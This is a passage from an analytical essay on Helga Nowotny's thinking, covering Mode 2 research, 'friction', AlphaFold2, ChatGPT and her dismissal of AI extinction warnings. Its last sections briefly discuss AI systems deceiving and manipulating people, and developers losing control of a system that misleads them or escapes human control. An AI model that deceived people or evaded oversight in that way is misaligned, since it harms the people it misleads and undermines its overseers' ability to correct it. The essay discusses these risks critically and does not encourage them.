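A passage from the book, quoted in openDemocracy's *The “future needs wisdom”*, suggests an answer to the first question, though Herzfeld's second question remains open. Nowotny writes that policy decisions usually involve aims that can't be measured on one scale, whereas a machine-learning system maximises a single quantity. A program can report how uncertain its predictions are and still be useful, as weather forecasts do. But it cannot settle whether an employment service should help the people who would gain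 most or those who are worst off. People have to argue about that, and wisdom might mean not letting a score hide the choice.

Another problem is that not everyone chooses the uncertainty they live with. Nowotny chose to fly a glider and had time to prepare. A jobseeker who loses a training place didn't choose that, and might reasonably prefer a secure income to an open future. Nowotny knows that young researchers have precarious jobs, and she tells them they have more room to act than they think. That may encourage them, but it doesn't help the jobseeker, who needs someone to change the rule.

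Her remark about funders who move uncertainty elsewhere fits the jobseeker's case better than the advice to embrace it. A service that uses scores to make its spending more predictable can leave jobseekers with less predictable lives. She does not draw this connection herself, but she wants more than personal wisdom. According to the text for her honorary doctorate in CUHK in Focus, a newsletter of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, she calls for regulation of AI so that the future stays open. To help the jobseeker, such regulation would have to let him challenge the decision, because understanding the score will not bring the training back.

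## Does her work on Mode 2 knowledge production enter her view of AI?

In the introduction to *In AI We Trust*, Nowotny mentions science and technology studies as her background but does not mention Mode 2, her best-known work. That work concerns changes in who does research, where they do it and who decides whether it is any good, rather than time or uncertainty. People now ask the same questions about AI companies, so readers might expect Mode 2 to figure in her account of AI.

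### Mode 1 and Mode 2

In *Helga Nowotny*, an interview about her career, Nowotny and Leroy (2009) discuss how the work on Mode 2 began. A Swedish research council wanted a better sense of where science was heading and asked Michael Gibbons to set up an international group. The members met for two or three days at a time, wrote parts at home and rewrote each other's drafts. The resulting book, *The New Production of Knowledge* (1994), has six authors, and because they wrote it this way, readers cannot tell which of its ideas are Nowotny's alone.

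Mode 1 is the authors' name for academic research as most people picture it. Scientists choose problems that matter to their discipline, universities protect their autonomy, and other scientists in the field judge the results. A soil chemist who studies how nitrate moves through clay because her colleagues disagree about it is doing Mode 1 research. Any use of her findings, such as cleaning up a town's wells, comes after the research.

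In Mode 2, the research would start with the town's wells. Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons (2003), in *‘Mode 2’ Revisited*, give it five features:

- Researchers work in a context of application. The people who need clean water help to define the problem, and the intended use shapes the methods from the beginning.
- The work is transdisciplinary. Chemists, doctors and farmers combine what they know, and the result may not belong to any discipline. Much of it stays with the people who took part and never reaches a journal.
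- Research happens in many kinds of places. Think tanks, consultancies and activist groups join in alongside universities.
- Researchers are reflexive, meaning that they keep examining their own questions, and the likely effects of their work, in conversation with the people it concerns. They are also accountable to those people.
- Quality control extends beyond scientific peers. Users have a say too, so people may have to live with several definitions of good research.

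### The agora and socially robust knowledge

The 1994 book said little about society, and three of its co-authors, Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons, tried to make up for this in *Re-Thinking Science* (2001). They argue that politics, the market, culture and science were once separate domains but now overlap. Scientists had long told the public how things were, and the public had begun to answer back.

The authors call the space where this happens the agora, after the public square of ancient Greek cities, which was used for both trade and politics. Companies sell the results of research there and politicians decide what to fund, but experts and members of the public also produce new knowledge by arguing with each other. In *The Need for Socially Robust Knowledge*, Nowotny gives the example of well-educated activists who took part in AIDS research and changed the statistical reasoning behind clinical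 trials.

Such arguments can make knowledge socially robust, meaning that it holds up outside the laboratory because the people it affects have helped to test and shape it. Suppose the soil chemist finds on a trial plot that farmers can protect the wells by spreading fertiliser only in early spring, but the farmers reply that their fields are too wet for tractors then. If they work out another schedule with her and the nitrate falls, the new advice is socially robust. If they merely talk her out of setting any limit, everyone may be content, but the water will still be unsafe. Nowotny told Leroy that social robustness has to build on reliable science, "otherwise we move on quicksand".

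The 2001 book also describes expertise as socially distributed, meaning that universities now share it with government offices, campaign groups and individuals. One reason to welcome this is that experts overreach. Nowotny told Leroy that every expert claims more than their professional competence can support, because the problems policymakers bring them depend so much on context. If a mayor asks a chemist who knows how nitrate moves whether to close the wells, the chemist's answer will include guesses about cost and public trust, and other people need to be able to question it.

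### Was Mode 2 new, and was it true?

Many critics objected that Mode 2 was not new. Olle Edqvist, who wrote about Swedish research policy, argued that distributed research had been the historical norm and that academic science was more recent. Others found the evidence thin. Diana Hicks and Sylvan Katz tested the book's claims about growing collaboration against publication data. They suggested that the trend probably came from inside science, after budgets and institutions had stopped growing in the 1970s, rather than from a new relationship with society.

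In their 2003 reply, Nowotny and colleagues said that both books were reflective essays, not empirical studies. This explains why the books contain little evidence, but it does not provide that evidence. Nowotny and colleagues also said that they had never meant Mode 2 as a new label for applied science. They granted that research communities had always crossed borders, but thought that instant communication had changed how these communities worked.

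Critics also complained that Nowotny and her co-authors mixed description with advocacy. Some read the 1994 book as a justification for subordinating research to markets and politics. Nowotny told Leroy that those who accused the group of promoting a neoliberal agenda were "blaming the messenger", but she also called the book "a manifesto in parts", which weakens that defence. In 2003, she and her co-authors accepted a related criticism, calling their neglect of power relationships one of the most significant weaknesses of both books.

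Anyone who applies Mode 2 to AI has to say whether they are using it to describe how research is done or to recommend how it should be done. The distinction matters for a company that answers to nobody, because it is a counterexample to the description but also the kind of company that most needs to follow the recommendation.

### "Bringing back friction"

Nowotny (2025), in *Bringing back friction*, focuses far more on power. She observes that many of the most spectacular advances in AI now come from corporate laboratories, because large companies can afford the computing. By her figures, about 90% of AI research funding is private. Companies can also keep their most advanced algorithms secret, which makes it harder to develop AI as a public good.

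Nowotny describes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a huge experiment on millions of users "without asking anyone's consent". In her 2023 preface, she had also written that early users gave valuable feedback on what could go wrong without knowing they were in a trial, and that there was no approval procedure and no protocol for limiting harm. This criticism is a little unfair to OpenAI, which announced ChatGPT as a research preview and asked for feedback. Also, nobody had to use it. Her complaint is stronger on behalf of people who never signed up, such as a teacher who had to rethink her homework assignments because her pupils were using ChatGPT.

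Nowotny's main example of research in a company is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shape a protein folds into. A doctoral student might once have spent a whole thesis on one protein, whereas AlphaFold2 has predicted the structures of about 200 million. She attributes this to a well-defined problem, ample computing power and a team that included statisticians, structural biologists, computational chemists and software engineers. The team was willing to work with a black box, which gives the folded shape but not the steps the protein takes to reach it. She suggests that a lack of expertise in protein science may have freed some members to be more creative.

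Nowotny sees this as a new, frictionless kind of interdisciplinary work. Scientists from different fields normally have to learn each other's language, and they may take frustratingly long to agree on what the problem is. AI can combine their knowledge without either step. She also mentions language models, trained in different disciplines, that hold "team meetings" under a human's guidance.

AlphaFold2 was less frictionless than this suggests, and much of the slow work had already been done in other laboratories. As Nowotny notes, the team relied on the Protein Data Bank, to which thousands of scientists had contributed their findings over many years, and biologists still have to check the predictions by experiment.

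Nowotny worries about companies and governments applying the laboratory's fast approach to social life, where people may not even agree that there is a problem. She does not object to speed in the laboratory itself. A biologist can check a predicted protein structure against an experiment, but no experiment can settle whether a city should build a new road. An AI system could summarise the residents' views and propose a compromise within seconds, but the residents would then miss the argument in which some of them might have changed their minds.

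This is why she wants to bring back friction, meaning deliberation, disagreement and delay. Nobody could walk without physical friction, and she thinks people need the social kind to reconsider what they want to achieve together. Friction also protects the variety of research approaches she calls epistemic diversity. She now co-leads a project that maps this diversity in AI, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Helga Nowotny*.

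She accepts that too much friction does harm, but she does not say how much is right or who should put up with it. A jobseeker gains from a delay that lets him contest a score, but not from a three-month wait for his benefits. Her contrast between laboratory problems and social ones suggests, though she does not say so, that automation is easiest to defend where people agree on the goal and can check the result, and that friction is most worthwhile where they disagree about the goal.

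### Does she connect Mode 2 with AI?

Nowotny never names Mode 2 in this essay and cites neither of the Mode 2 books. She does cite *The Cunning of Uncertainty*, *In AI We Trust* and a chapter, "Rediscovering friction", published in 1998 between the two Mode 2 books, so her idea of friction has a separate source in her earlier work. Her memoir has separate chapters on Mode 2 and AI, and the reference list of her 2022 conversation with Esposito includes her books on time, uncertainty and AI but not those on Mode 2.

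Some of the essay's wording recalls Mode 2. For example, Nowotny writes about carrying the efficiency of AI research into the many "contexts of application in society". But whether or not she meant to, she has reversed the 1994 idea that research begins in the context of application. In the essay, a method arrives there after it has succeeded in the laboratory.

Any further connection is a reconstruction, and the most convincing one concerns independent experts. In the 1970s, Nowotny studied the Austrian government's information campaign on nuclear power. Its organizers could not find as many experts opposed to nuclear power as they wanted, which she blamed on historical legacy and the institutions in which scientists worked. In the 2023 preface, she writes that no university has the computing power or the data to check the safety measures that AI companies announce. In both cases, public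 debate suffers because few people can contradict the powerful side with expert knowledge.

In the preface, she suggests a new kind of legislation that would keep adapting to people's experience of living with AI. This resembles socially robust knowledge because the people affected would help shape the rules, but she does not use the term there.

### Are AI companies doing Mode 2 research?

The development of AlphaFold2 and ChatGPT fits Mode 2 in some respects. The AlphaFold2 team mixed disciplines, worked outside a university and organised itself around a problem. OpenAI learned from how people used ChatGPT, so use and research went on together.

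ChatGPT fits Mode 2 much less well on accountability. In Mode 2, the people affected by research help decide what it studies. ChatGPT's users could report a bad answer but had no say in what OpenAI built next, and people who did not use it had even less influence. Customers can take their money elsewhere, but the teacher with the homework problem was not necessarily a customer.

Secrecy makes quality control harder too. In 2003, Nowotny and colleagues warned that commercial confidentiality keeps findings from circulating freely, even though the quality of science depends largely on others being able to refute them. Disclosure varies by company and by product. DeepMind published AlphaFold2's method and code in 2021, whereas OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's architecture and training data.

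Mode 2 is therefore somewhat weak as a description. Nowotny and her co-authors presented its features as parts of one new way of doing research, but a laboratory can evidently work on applications with a mixed team and still answer mainly to its owners. Mode 2 is more useful here as a standard, because it shows what the companies lack. As a standard, it also needs the account Nowotny adds in the friction essay of who owns the computers and can therefore refuse to be held accountable.

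### Existential risk as "a willful distraction"

Some leading AI companies warn that future AI might wipe out humanity. In the friction essay, Nowotny calls such warnings "a willful distraction" from problems that need attention now, such as job losses, manipulation and the power of a few companies over governments. Her main reason is that the companies continue to build what they warn about. She also sees AI as a powerful tool that follows the path of earlier innovations and cannot exist without people to supply its energy and materials. Three members of the Austrian Academy of Sciences share her priorities. In ÖAW's *KI*, they respond to warnings from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by discussing present dangers.

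Nowotny had been more cautious in 2023, when she only asked in the preface whether such speculation came from people with an interest in distracting the public. She also discussed the open letter of March 2023, in which more than a thousand executives, engineers and other specialists called for a six-month pause in developing the next generation of AI. She thought the pause hardly realistic and reported criticism of the letter's hype, but she found many of the letter's reasons sensible.

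A company's interests are a good reason to check its claims, but they do not show how likely the danger is. If the owner of a reservoir warns that the dam may burst and keeps filling it, people downstream may conclude that the owner is reckless or is lying for some advantage. But whether the dam holds depends on the concrete and the water, so they should send an engineer to inspect it. In the case of AI, building the system while warning about it does not even prove insincerity, because an executive who expects rivals to build a dangerous system anyway may both fear it and build it.

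People outside the companies also warn of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, whose Nobel Prize Nowotny mentions in the same essay, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, signed the open letter. They may be wrong, but a wish to sell AI does not explain their warnings.

Concerns about AI's present harms and about extinction also overlap. Nowotny warns that AI can manipulate and deceive people. A system that deceives a customer does harm today, and people who fear extinction worry about the same ability because developers may lose control of a system that misleads them. Research on deception would help with both problems. Talk of extinction could still draw attention away from lost jobs, but Nowotny offers no evidence that it has.

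Her confidence fits poorly with her view of uncertainty. She writes that AI is "unlikely" to wipe out humanity, but unlikely disasters can still deserve preparation, and Nowotny herself complains that governments were unprepared for the pandemic. Pandemics have happened many times, whereas AI has never wiped out a species, so there is no record from which to estimate the risk. That is a reason to distrust precise figures, whether high or low, but it does not justify dismissing the question.

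Elsewhere in the friction essay she is more open, writing that the co-evolution of people and machines has no fixed goal and that whether machines will ever do without human support "remains speculation". This is much closer to the attitude she recommends in her other work. According to a review of her German memoir, Nowotny considers wisdom unthinkable without modesty.

Her remark to Leroy about experts applies here too. A sociologist of science can explain well why a company might prefer to talk about distant dangers. But whether a future system could escape human control is largely a technical question, and she claims more about it than her expertise can support.
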